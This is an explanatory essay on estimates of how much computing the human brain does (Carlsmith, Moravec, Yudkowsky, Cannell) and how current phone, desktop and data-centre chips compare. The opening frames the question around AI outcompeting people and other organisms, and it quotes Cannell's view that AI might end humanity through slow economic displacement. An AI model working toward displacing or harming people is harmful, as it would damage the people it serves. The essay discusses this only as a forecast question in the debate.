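# Brains, Computers and Living Things: Whether Small Machines Out-compute the Brain and Whether AI Would Outcompete Organisms

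## The claim, its steps and its units

The human brain and the digital computer both take in information, store it and act on it, and engineers have tried for about fifty years to measure the two on one scale. Some writers conclude from these attempts that the brain is a weak computer compared with a small digital device that exists or could be built. They infer that a general-purpose AI system, one able to do most kinds of mental work that people do, would outcompete humans. The strongest version of the claim extends to plants, bacteria and all other living things.

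Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. The brain performs some amount of computing, which one can estimate.
2. A small device can match or exceed that amount.
3. A machine with a surplus of computing over the brain can think better than people do.
4. Machines that think better than people can displace people and other organisms.

Estimating how much computing the brain does is a question for neuroscience, and matching that estimate to a device is mostly a question for engineering. The step from computing to thinking is harder to assign to a field. A warehouse of idle processors has plenty of computing power but no thoughts, so thinking also requires something more, at least software. The step from thinking to displacement belongs to economics and ecology. Bacteria survive without thinking, so anyone who takes this step needs to explain how better thinking turns into energy, materials,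 territory or money.

### Where the claim came from

The hardware comparison owes much to the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that when he worked on simple stereo vision in the early 1970s, a mainframe computer was far too slow to do it in real time. He concluded that AI lacked computing power. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked ideas. By 1974 Moravec had a rough figure for the brain of a trillion (10^12) operations per second, where an operation is one simple act such as an addition. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the known functions of the retina and got 10 trillion. In the 1990s he changed the scaling and got 100 trillion.

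The part about living things has a separate origin. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a book about machines that would assemble products molecule by molecule. Some would be self-replicating, able to build working copies of themselves from materials around them. In a passage reproduced by the Foresight Institute, Drexler warned that artificial plants with "leaves" no better than the solar cells of the day "could out-compete real plants", and that tough artificial bacteria could out-compete real bacteria. In that warning, the artificial organisms win because they are tough and copy themselves quickly, not because they are intelligent. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) wrote that nobody needs to build tiny self-replicating machines, because a desktop-sized factory would be simpler and more efficient.

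In the 1990s, Moravec predicted that machine intelligence would follow the necessary hardware after a delay. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary processing power and memory in the 2020s. *Rise of the Robots*, an article he wrote at about the same time, predicted that robot brains of that power would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. He argued that AI had advanced as fast as its researchers' computers improved. The economist Robin Hanson challenged this in an exchange hosted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). If progress depends on the median researcher's computer, Hanson asked, why not give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest?

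Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, set off the recent debate with a statement he made almost in passing. He was responding to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, that forecast AI partly from the brain's computing. The report gave a 50% chance of "transformative AI" by 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the dispute. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) attacked that whole method. He argued that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Of these, only the amount of available computing follows a smooth curve.

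Yudkowsky then added that a sufficiently skilled builder could make a mind as powerful as a human one with fewer operations per second than the brain uses. One reason he gave was that the brain computes roughly half a million times less efficiently than physics allows at its temperature. In the essay, an imaginary dialogue, a character called Moravec predicts strong AI for around 2010, when supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations per second. The real Moravec remembers making a milder forecast in the 1980s, that a $10,000 computer would have that power by 2020 or 2030.

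Jacob Cannell, who works on graphics processors and neural networks, replied at length in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). He reads Yudkowsky's case as assuming that the brain is inefficient hardware, that it runs inefficient software, that both could be improved enormously, and that artificial minds would be alien to ours. Cannell calls each of these assumptions mostly wrong. Yet he writes that if AI does end humanity, it will probably do so slowly, by outcompeting people economically. He therefore defends the last step of the argument while rejecting the claim that the brain is a poor computer.

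### Three meanings of "small device"

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "device", which writers use for objects of very different standing.

One is a chip on sale now. Anyone can buy it, run a program on it and measure the heat it gives off, so the arguments are about which measurements matter. In an essay on Edge, written when personal computers were far slower than today, Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about a million personal computers of the time. He added that the number would rise, "maybe a lot", if each neuron were imitated separately instead of doing the same job more efficiently.

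Another is a molecular computer designed on paper. The best-known example is Drexler's rod logic, in which molecule-sized sliding rods block or release one another to perform logical operations. Engineers can calculate how fast such a machine should run and how much energy it should use, but nobody has built one to check. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed Drexler's designs in 2006. Drexler quotes its finding that properties such as speed, error rate and efficiency "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence".

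The last is a machine limited only by physics, for which there is a bound but no design. The usual bound is the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit of information must release, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. No machine that erases bits can release less heat than this per bit on average, and perhaps no practical machine can come near it. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 reply to Cannell, argues that such limits must be kept separate from practical engineering constraints, such as whether superconducting wires are too awkward to use. Only a limit from physics could show that no future inventor could ever build a more efficient computer than the brain.

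The price, speed and efficiency used in an argument must all belong to the same device. The price of a computer on sale, the speed of a design that exists only on paper and the efficiency set by the physical bound do not together describe any machine.

The word "small" also needs care, because the importance of size depends on what the machine does. One commenter on Cannell's essay objected that a superintelligence could simply make "a brain the size of a factory", using ordinary processors and a great deal of electricity. That seems a fair point for mental work done over a network, where size matters mainly because of its cost. Size matters more directly for a machine that has to carry its computer, as an animal carries its brain.

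### Neurons, operations and joules

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other cells. When these signals add up to enough, it fires a nerve impulse (or spike), a brief electrical pulse that travels along the cell's output fibre. The fibre's branches end at synapses, the junctions between neurons. Each synapse has a strength, which sets how far an arriving impulse pushes the next neuron towards or away from firing. Learning changes these strengths. A synaptic operation is the response of one synapse to one incoming impulse.

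Neurons are slow compared with electronics. Yudkowsky says a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times per second, and at any given time most fire much less often. He also cites the "100-step rule", a rule of thumb from neuroscience that whatever the brain does in the time it takes to recognise something, it must do in no more than about a hundred sequential steps.

The common unit of computer work is the floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a form like 6.02 × 10^23, which can represent very large or very small quantities with a few digits. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second. Moravec used MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction might add two numbers or store the result in memory. The two units are not interchangeable, but the difference matters little in rough comparisons, and people in this debate usually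 care about orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

A synaptic operation has no fixed equivalent in FLOP/s, which causes much of the disagreement about how much computing the brain does. It could count as a single multiplication, as many operations if the chemistry inside the synapse matters to thought, or as less than one if a program could get the same result by a shortcut.

The comparison can also run in either direction. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, rates animals and machines by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic their behaviour, which puts the human brain at about 100 million MIPS. He also rates a person imitating a computer by working through its instructions one at a time, which gives less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction per second. The two ratings of the same brain differ by fourteen orders of magnitude. A pocket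 calculator does beat everyone alive on the second rating, but that has little to do with who would outcompete whom, so the argument needs the first.

Memory is the amount of information a machine can hold, measured in bytes (one byte holds about one letter of English text). Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second a processor can read from its memory. A chip with a high FLOP/s figure can still spend much of its time idle, waiting for numbers to arrive from memory. A synapse avoids this wait because its strength is stored where it is used.

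Energy is measured in joules. One joule will lift a small apple about a metre. A watt is one joule per second, and the brain runs on roughly 20 watts, about as much as a dim light bulb. Dividing operations per second by watts gives operations per joule, the measure of energy efficiency.

### Two machines, several rankings

Suppose one computer, Solo, has a single fast processor, and another, Crowd, has a million slow ones. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

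| | Solo | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Serial speed (steps per second, one after another) | 10 billion | 100,000 |
| Throughput (total operations per second) | 10 billion | 100 billion |
| Memory | 16 gigabytes | 1,000 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 5 gigabytes per second | 1,000 gigabytes per second |
| Power | 10 watts | 200 watts |
| Energy efficiency (operations per joule) | 1 billion | 500 million |

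If both machines are given a trillion additions that do not depend on one another, Crowd spreads them over its million processors and finishes in 10 seconds, while Solo takes 100 seconds. But Crowd uses 2,000 joules, twice as much as Solo's 1,000.

If each addition needs the result of the one before, Solo still takes 100 seconds. Crowd can use only one processor at a time, so its high throughput doesn't help, and the job takes 10 million seconds, or nearly four months.

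A third job is to perform one operation on each of 10 billion one-byte numbers. Solo could do the arithmetic in one second but needs two seconds to fetch the numbers, so the job takes at least two seconds. Crowd fetches them in a hundredth of a second and needs a tenth of a second for the arithmetic. Crowd is therefore about twenty times faster, although its throughput is only ten times higher. If the list were twenty times longer, Solo could not hold it in memory.

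The brain is built much more like Crowd than like Solo. A machine that performs a thousand operations one after another each second can simulate one that performs a thousand in parallel, but the reverse is not true in general. In the example, Solo is never more than ten times slower than Crowd if arithmetic is the only constraint, but Crowd can be 100,000 times slower than Solo. Yudkowsky bases one of his arguments on this asymmetry, inferring that some tasks that take a brain an enormous number of parallel operations would need far fewer on a fast serial machine.

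The condition about arithmetic matters a lot, though. Cannell notes that graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, can do arithmetic a hundred to a thousand times faster than they can move numbers in and out of memory. He counts the brain's memory traffic as roughly equal to its arithmetic. A chip that matches the brain in FLOP/s may therefore fall well short of it in memory bandwidth.

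## How much computing the brain does

Chip makers publish the FLOP/s of their chips, but the figure for a brain has to be estimated. Ajeya Cotra's forecast, the one Yudkowsky attacked, drew on *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any mental task a human brain can. His examples include solving a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a paper for the journal *Nature* within a week.

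He considered four methods of estimating how much computing the brain does. One can model the brain's mechanisms and count the arithmetic, or find a machine that already imitates part of the brain and scale its computing up to the whole brain. One can also calculate how much arithmetic the brain's energy supply could support, or measure the signals between neurons and infer the computing from them.

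### Counting synapses and impulses

Carlsmith puts most weight on modelling the brain's mechanisms. Simulating every molecule would take an enormous computer, so he looks only at the signals that cells send one another. A model that receives the same signals as a neuron and sends out the same signals can take the neuron's place, even if it leaves out most of the chemistry inside. Much of the estimate then comes down to one multiplication:

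FLOP/s = number of synapses × mean firing rate × FLOP per synaptic operation

Multiplying the number of synapses by their firing rate gives the number of synaptic operations in the brain each second. Multiplying that by the amount of arithmetic a computer needs to imitate one synaptic operation gives an estimate of how much computing the brain does.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
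| Mean firing rate (impulses per second) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Synaptic operations per second | 10^13 | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| FLOP per synaptic operation | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^15 | 10^17 |

The low and high values are Carlsmith's. Each middle value is the geometric mean of the two, so the middle total is a hundred times the low total and a hundredth of the high one.

The highest and lowest estimates of the brain's computing differ by a factor of 10,000. This range comes from uncertainty about the number of synapses (a factor of 10), the firing rate (another 10) and the amount of arithmetic per synaptic operation (100). The amount of arithmetic is also the hardest to settle, because measuring a synapse does not show how much of its behaviour matters to thought.

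Neuroscientists can count synapses, but with difficulty. Synapses are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, so seeing them requires an electron microscope, and they start to decay soon after death. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, and the average neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses by most estimates.

Carlsmith estimates the firing rate mainly from the brain's energy use. Many earlier writers assumed about 100 impulses per second, which some neurons can reach but few sustain. He cites a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 impulses per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 per second would use more than the whole body. Lennie estimated a rate of 0.16 per second for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Direct recordings often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells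 and may miss large numbers that rarely fire. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted still preferred rates of 1 to 10 per second. A rate of 10 would raise the high total to 10^18 FLOP/s.

The case for counting one FLOP per synaptic operation is that a program can imitate an arriving impulse by adding the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. It doesn't need to multiply, because an impulse either arrives or doesn't. The addition also doesn't have to be very precise. One study found that a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits of information, while a standard FLOP works on 32-bit numbers.

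The higher value, 100 FLOP, covers details that this picture leaves out. The effect of an impulse builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for calculating how it changes. Synapses are also unreliable, and some pass on only a small fraction of the impulses that reach them. Learning adds computation too, because the program has to update the synapses' strengths. Carlsmith's best guess is that 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic operation would cover learning as well, partly because the usual way of training artificial neural networks only about doubles the arithmetic of each pass through the network. But he counts learning among his largest uncertainties, since nobody knows what procedure the brain uses.

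A program must also calculate when each neuron fires. This can take substantial computing even though the brain has at least a thousand times more synapses than neurons, because a typical synapse receives one impulse per second or fewer, while the program may have to recalculate each neuron's voltage a thousand times per second. For 10^11 neurons, the simple units of an artificial neural network would need about 10^13 FLOP/s if the program updated them every 10 milliseconds. A two-equation model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, updated every millisecond, would need about 10^15. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic description of the electric currents through a neuron's membrane, would need about 10^17, though Carlsmith thinks it is more detailed than necessary. All three figures fall within the range for synapses, so after rounding he leaves the overall range at 10^13 to 10^17.

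The table relies on Carlsmith's assumption that a synapse needs no computation when no impulse arrives. Some brain simulations update every synapse at every step. At 1,000 steps per second, even one FLOP per update would require 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s for 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, which reaches the top of his range. Carlsmith replies that in a simple model nothing changes at a silent synapse, so there is nothing to calculate. That seems right if a synapse only stores a strength, but less so if chemical processes inside it keep running between impulses and affect what it does next.

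Carlsmith judges that the brain's other ways of signalling would not add much to the total. Neuropeptides, a class of larger signalling molecules, spread slowly through the space between cells, and a neuron may fire several hundred times before it releases one packet of them. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron. He is less sure about the direct electrical connections between some neurons. A program might have to update these every millisecond, and they would then make up most of the total unless they were about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses. On these he mostly defers to neuroscientists, who treat them as secondary.

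The method can also produce estimates that are far too high. Carlsmith imagines applying it to a V100, a graphics chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times per second. Someone who did not know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times the chip's actual rate of about 10^14. Counting synapses may lead to a similar overestimate. In one study, the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons varied along only about ten dimensions, which suggests that many neurons duplicate one another's work and that a program could handle them as a group.

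Carlsmith finds the arguments for smaller numbers more convincing than those for larger ones. Earlier estimates of this kind range from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. Their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because nearly all of them multiply the number of synapses by firing rate, and a flaw in that method would affect every estimate that uses it.

### Scaling up from the retina

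Moravec avoided counting synapses by starting from a job that he knew how to program. The retina, a thin layer of neural tissue in the eye, does the first stage of visual processing and sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. In his essay on Edge, Moravec describes dozens of neurons at each of a million points testing, about ten times per second, for a still or moving edge. Efficient vision programs need about 100 calculations for a similar test, which gives:

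1 million points × 10 tests per second × 100 calculations = 10^9 calculations per second

By Moravec's figures, the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. He rounded this ratio to 100,000 and multiplied it by his estimate for the retina, which gave 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain, or about a thousand per neuron.

Other ways of scaling give other answers. Carlsmith compares several:

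| Basis for scaling | Brain as a multiple of the retina | Calculations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1 million | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 |

Even the comparison by mass is uncertain, because Moravec put the retina's weight at 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar puts it at 0.4 grams. Anders Sandberg, who studies brain emulation, objected to scaling by volume because the retina and the rest of the brain have different structures, and preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so counting them makes the rest of the brain look less powerful than it is. He also argued that vision matters so much to survival that evolution has probably made the retina more efficient than average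 neural tissue. If so, scaling by mass would, if anything, overestimate the brain's computing.

A more serious problem is that Moravec's estimate counts only the retina's detection of edges and motion. The retina also adjusts to changes in brightness over many orders of magnitude, and its output partly corrects for the delay in tracking a moving object. It can also signal that an expected flash has failed to appear.

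Two research groups have since trained deep neural networks (artificial networks with several layers of units) to predict the impulses that retinal cells send to the brain, one using cells from salamanders and the other cells from primates. Carlsmith estimates that these networks need about 10^7 and 10^8 FLOP/s for each output cell, compared with 1,000 calculations per second in Moravec's estimate. Scaling Carlsmith's figures up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

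Part of this gap probably exists because doing a job can take less computing than reproducing how cells do it. Moravec's program has to find edges, while the networks have to match the impulses of particular cells. No one has shown that the networks must be so large, either. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, needs about 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images per second. The salamander network would need twice that to predict the output of 2,500 cells looking at a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, which is much smaller than the photographs. Carlsmith treats the retinal networks as weak evidence for higher numbers, but he is unsure how they would scale to a full retina.

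Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, makes a separate estimate from the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. He starts with EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts images using 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so if 1% of its capacity goes to sorting images, that job takes up 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. If the program would need 100 times more computing to sort images as well as people do, the job takes 10^12 FLOP/s and the whole brain's work takes 10^15 to 10^16. More and less generous guesses widen the range to 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

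Carlsmith calls these guesses "very made-up". The guess about what share of the cortex sorts images is especially doubtful, because an animal's visual cortex also carries signals about the animal's own movements and predictions of what it will see next. So the close match with the synapse estimate is only slightly reassuring.

### Energy and communication as checks

The brain's power supply suggests an upper limit on how much it can compute. On 20 watts, a computer working at the Landauer limit could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits per second, which would allow 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each FLOP erased a single bit. The figure falls to about 10^21 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and to about 10^19 FLOP/s with the multiplying circuits of current chips.

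This ceiling applies to what a computer could do with the brain's energy, but a computer that imitates the brain might need to do more. Some physical processes, such as milk swirling into coffee, use little energy but take a great deal of arithmetic to predict. The brain might use such processes, and in principle a computer can also do complicated work while erasing very few bits. Several experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the number of bits the brain erases is far greater than the number of FLOP a computer would need to match it. He agrees that the requirement is probably below the ceiling, but says physics alone doesn't prove it.

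Estimates based on communication disagree. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely compared the brain's internal communication with that of a V100 chip and thought the brain's looked similar or worse. If computing capacity scales with communication capacity, the brain would need about 10^14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts, a research group, used a measure of how quickly supercomputers follow links through a large network. It counted each impulse that reaches a synapse as one link followed, and estimated that the brain follows 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 links per second. Eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link they could follow per second. Applying the same ratio to the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

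The second estimate depends mostly on the ratio, which describes machines that engineers built largely for arithmetic. If the brain does only one operation per signal, the FLOP/s figure falls to the number of links. Cannell assumes roughly this when he counts the brain's memory traffic as equal to its arithmetic. Carlsmith did not check either estimate and gives them little weight.

### What "enough" means

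Combining the methods, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for a computer with the right software to match the brain's abilities. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is necessary at under 10%. These probabilities are his personal judgements. He says the experts he consulted were not a representative sample, and that the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates.

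To explain "enough", he imagines someone who wants to build a bridge and knows of only one other bridge across the river. The number of bricks in the old bridge is certainly enough. A better design might need far fewer, but the builder can't tell from the count how many fewer. Similarly, a machine running a well-designed program might think as well as a person with much less than 10^15 FLOP/s.

A computer that exceeds Carlsmith's estimate may still fail to match the brain. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and memory bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy, and many real computers don't. He also assumes that somebody has written or trained the software, which he warns could be extremely difficult even when the hardware is available.

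### Emulating a brain in detail

Much larger numbers appear in work on whole brain emulation, which aims to copy a particular brain in enough detail that the copy behaves like the original. A 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a separate estimate for each level of detail. Carlsmith reports that they start at 10^15 FLOP/s for a model that treats neurons in groups, and rise to 10^18 for a network of individually firing neurons, 10^25 for a model of the brain's metabolism, 10^27 for tracking the states of protein complexes, and 10^43 for following the random behaviour of single molecules.

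The range spans 28 orders of magnitude because each finer level has more parts to track and usually needs shorter time steps. A finer level copies more of the brain's detail without making it more capable, so the high figures do not show that matching human performance takes that much computing. They would matter if no simpler model could do the brain's job, or if the goal were to preserve a particular person. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, the consensus was for a level between networks of firing neurons and metabolism, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Carlsmith points out that people who attend such a workshop are not very representative of neuroscientists.

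Choosing the right level is difficult because researchers would need to know which details affect what the brain does. They cannot yet record everything that reaches a single neuron in a living animal, so they cannot fully test a model of one. Even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, has been hard to simulate. Biologists have had a map of its neural connections since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith does not think a shortage of FLOP/s was the main obstacle.

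Better measurements might not be enough. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of brain research to a simulation of the 6502, a simple microprocessor. They could observe and alter anything in the chip, and engineers already knew exactly how it worked. The methods found patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip organised its processing. If those methods fail on a simple chip, it is hard to be confident about which details of a brain a model can leave out.

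### One neuron as a deep network

One objection to Carlsmith's central figure is that it may greatly underestimate how much computing a single neuron does. A neuron receives most of its signals on dendrites, which are branching fibres that extend from the cell body. Signals that arrive close together on one branch can amplify or suppress each other before they reach the cell body, so adding them up may miss some of what the neuron does.

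David Beniaguev and colleagues tested this in a study circulated in 2020 and published in 2021. They took a very detailed computer model of one kind of neuron from the cortex, fed it random inputs, and trained artificial networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. They needed a seven-layer network to do this well. It scored 0.99 at predicting the timing of impulses, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the difficulty came from a well-known mechanism, the NMDA receptors, which are molecules at the synapse whose response depends on the neuron's voltage. When the researchers removed the receptors' effect, a much smaller network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

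Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. With one such network for each of 10^11 neurons, the whole brain would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about two million times his central figure.

He accepts that the result suggests hidden complexity, but gives several reasons why the number may be too high. Beniaguev and colleagues say that a smaller network might do as well, so theirs sets an upper bound on the neuron's complexity. The network also had to predict each impulse and the neuron's voltage very precisely. The brain may not depend on such precision, since it keeps working despite noise that shifts the timing of impulses.

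Dario Amodei, who advised on Carlsmith's report, offered a more general argument from the shape of the dendrites. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a more complicated rule that takes 10 FLOP to decide the output, the total is 1,010 FLOP. If it instead has ten branches, each adding up 100 inputs and applying its own rule before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. A tree cannot have more branching points than inputs, so under these assumptions dendrites increase the FLOP needed at most about elevenfold.

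But this argument compares two models that both process every input at every step, while Carlsmith's own estimate counts only the impulses that arrive. If a program had to recalculate 100 or 1,000 branches every millisecond, the computing needed could still rise by a factor of 100 or 1,000. So the tree argument is stronger as a case against the most extreme estimates than as a defense of the figure of 10^15.

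A system also can't necessarily perform the computation needed to predict it. A supercomputer can simulate a hurricane, for example, but nobody could use a hurricane as a supercomputer. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a real neuron a task that a network like theirs can perform, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano is very sceptical that a single neuron could learn this. If one did, the case for much larger estimates of the brain's computing would become strong.

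### Whether synapses and FLOP can be compared

Another objection is that the comparison makes no sense, because the rate for converting synaptic operations into FLOP depends on the task. Two electric currents add when they flow into the same wire, while a digital chip needs many transistors to add two numbers. But people are very slow at doing a chip's arithmetic by hand.

Carlsmith largely agrees. He returns to his bridge example, this time with a steel bridge, and asks how many bricks it is equivalent to. The question seems to have no answer until someone says what the bricks are supposed to achieve. "The FLOP/s equivalent of the brain" is unclear in the same way. It could mean the least computing needed to do the brain's tasks by any method, to do them the way the brain does, or to do them with a system that engineers could realistically find. Each reading gives a different number, and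 the second also needs a rule for how closely the method must match the brain's.

The objection does not undermine his question, because he asks only whether some number of FLOP/s would be enough to do the tasks, not whether the brain performs FLOP. Similarly, one can ask how many bricks it would take to build a bridge that carries as much traffic as a steel one without assuming that the steel bridge contains any bricks.

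The objection does rule out some common claims, however. Nobody has shown that the brain "performs 10^15 FLOP/s", and a chip rated at 10^16 FLOP/s is not equivalent to ten brains. The argument that small machines out-compute the brain has to start from the weaker premise that a certain amount of digital computing would be enough to do what the brain does. Ten times that amount might do the same work ten times faster or run ten copies, or it might add nothing if the extra arithmetic has no use.

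### Why 10 bits per second is a different measure

Comparisons between people and machines also use a much smaller number, the rate at which human behaviour conveys information. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist who studies the retina, suggested to Carlsmith that people's movements carry only about 10 to 40 bits per second. Meister and Jieyu Zheng later put the rate for all human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so at that rate a person makes the equivalent of ten yes-or-no choices each second, which looks very slow next to digital devices.

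But the figure measures how much information comes out, which is a poor guide to how much work went into choosing it. A chess player may think for ten minutes and then make one of about thirty legal moves, which takes roughly five bits to specify. A cheap video player does very little that we would call thinking, yet it puts out millions of bits per second.

Carlsmith gives an extreme case from mathematics. RSA-240 is a number of about 800 bits that is the product of two primes, and finding them took many processor cores a combined total of about 900 years. A single core would have produced the smaller prime at about one bit every two years, while performing around two billion steps per second.

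The brain also takes in far more information than it puts out. By one estimate, each retina receives about 36 billion bits per second and sends on about 20 million. Much of the brain's work is reducing this input to a few useful choices, and counting only the choices leaves that work out.

Several experts told Carlsmith that a neuron probably does fairly simple computation, because it receives and sends so few bits. He thinks this may turn out to be a good argument, since neurons do not appear to be doing anything like factoring large numbers, which takes a lot of computation but few bits of input and output. Nobody has yet turned the argument into an estimate in FLOP/s.

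## What present chips do by comparison

The maker of one desktop computer the size of a thick paperback rates it at 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, and a single data-centre chip is many times faster. Neither has enough memory to store one number for each of the brain's synapses.

The desktop computer is the DGX Spark from NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips. It measures 15 by 15 by 5 centimetres and weighs 1.2 kilograms. The data-centre chip is Rubin, a graphics processor that NVIDIA sells in racks of 72.

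Makers of phone chips tend to advertise how much faster a chip is than the last one, so its absolute speed usually has to be worked out from more than one source. Jon Peddie Research, a firm of chip analysts, expected Qualcomm's 2025 phone chip, the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, to perform 100 trillion operations per second. Qualcomm claims 35% more AI performance for this year's top model, the Elite Extreme Gen 6, according to Business Today's *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6 series is here*, which would bring it to about 135 trillion. Samsung rates its slower Exynos 2500 at 59 trillion, according to *Samsung Exynos 2500 Spec Sheet Gets Released* (2025).

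| | Phone chip (Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6) | Desktop AI computer (DGX Spark) | Data-centre chip (Rubin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second | about 1.35 × 10^14, probably on 8-bit whole numbers | 10^15 at 4 bits | 5 × 10^16 at 4 bits; 1.75 × 10^16 at 8 bits; 4 × 10^15 at 16 bits |
| Memory | up to 24 gigabytes | 128 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | about 85 gigabytes per second | 273 gigabytes per second | 19,200 gigabytes per second |
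| Power | a few watts | 140 watts for the chip, 240 for the power supply | about 2,500 watts |

The phone's bandwidth is estimated from its memory speed, assuming the 64-bit connection usual in phones. The estimate is at least in the right range, since Apple's *MacBook Neo* specifications give 60 gigabytes per second for the A18 Pro, which is also an iPhone chip. Rubin's power figure is the power of a 100-megawatt site divided by its 40,000 chips, so it includes power for other equipment. Rubin's bandwidth is now slightly lower than the 22,000 gigabytes per second that Tom's Hardware reported at the launch in January 2026.

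### Raw arithmetic

Dividing each rating by the low, middle and high estimates for the brain gives the number of "brains" each device is worth on arithmetic alone:

| | Low (10^13 FLOP/s) | Middle (10^15) | High (10^17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, peak | 14 | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| DGX Spark, 4-bit | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 5,000 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 1,750 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 400 | 4 | 0.04 |
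| Rubin, 32-bit | 13 | 0.13 | 0.001 |

A phone out-computes the brain only on the low estimate or, narrowly, on Moravec's figure of 10^14. If a phone chip's simple operations count as instructions, Moravec's forecast that cheap machines would reach that figure in the 2020s has come true.

The claim that a desktop computer matches the brain holds on the middle estimate only if the computer is rated in the most favourable way. The claim is much safer for Rubin, which exceeds the middle estimate at 4, 8 or 16 bits. No single chip in the table reaches the high estimate, but two Rubins would at 4 bits, or six at 8 bits.

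### Why 4-bit ratings flatter a chip

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Circuits that multiply 4-bit numbers are small, so designers can fit far more of them on a chip than circuits for 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. NVIDIA rates its Rubin chip at 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s for 4-bit numbers, about 1,500 times the rate of 3.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s it gives for 64-bit numbers.

Thinking may not need high-precision numbers. A synapse's strength seems to hold about 5 bits, and *Brain Efficiency*, a 2022 essay by Cannell, cites research that artificial networks need around 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn well. They can work with far fewer after training. Because a brain never stops learning, Rubin's 8-bit row is the fairest comparison with it. Some would choose a lower precision, since NVIDIA now also gives a 4-bit rating for training, 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

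The highest ratings also depend on a feature called sparsity. When a network contains many zeros in a suitable pattern, the chip skips the multiplications by zero, but the rating still includes them. Both the Spark's 10^15 and Rubin's 5 × 10^16 include these skipped multiplications.

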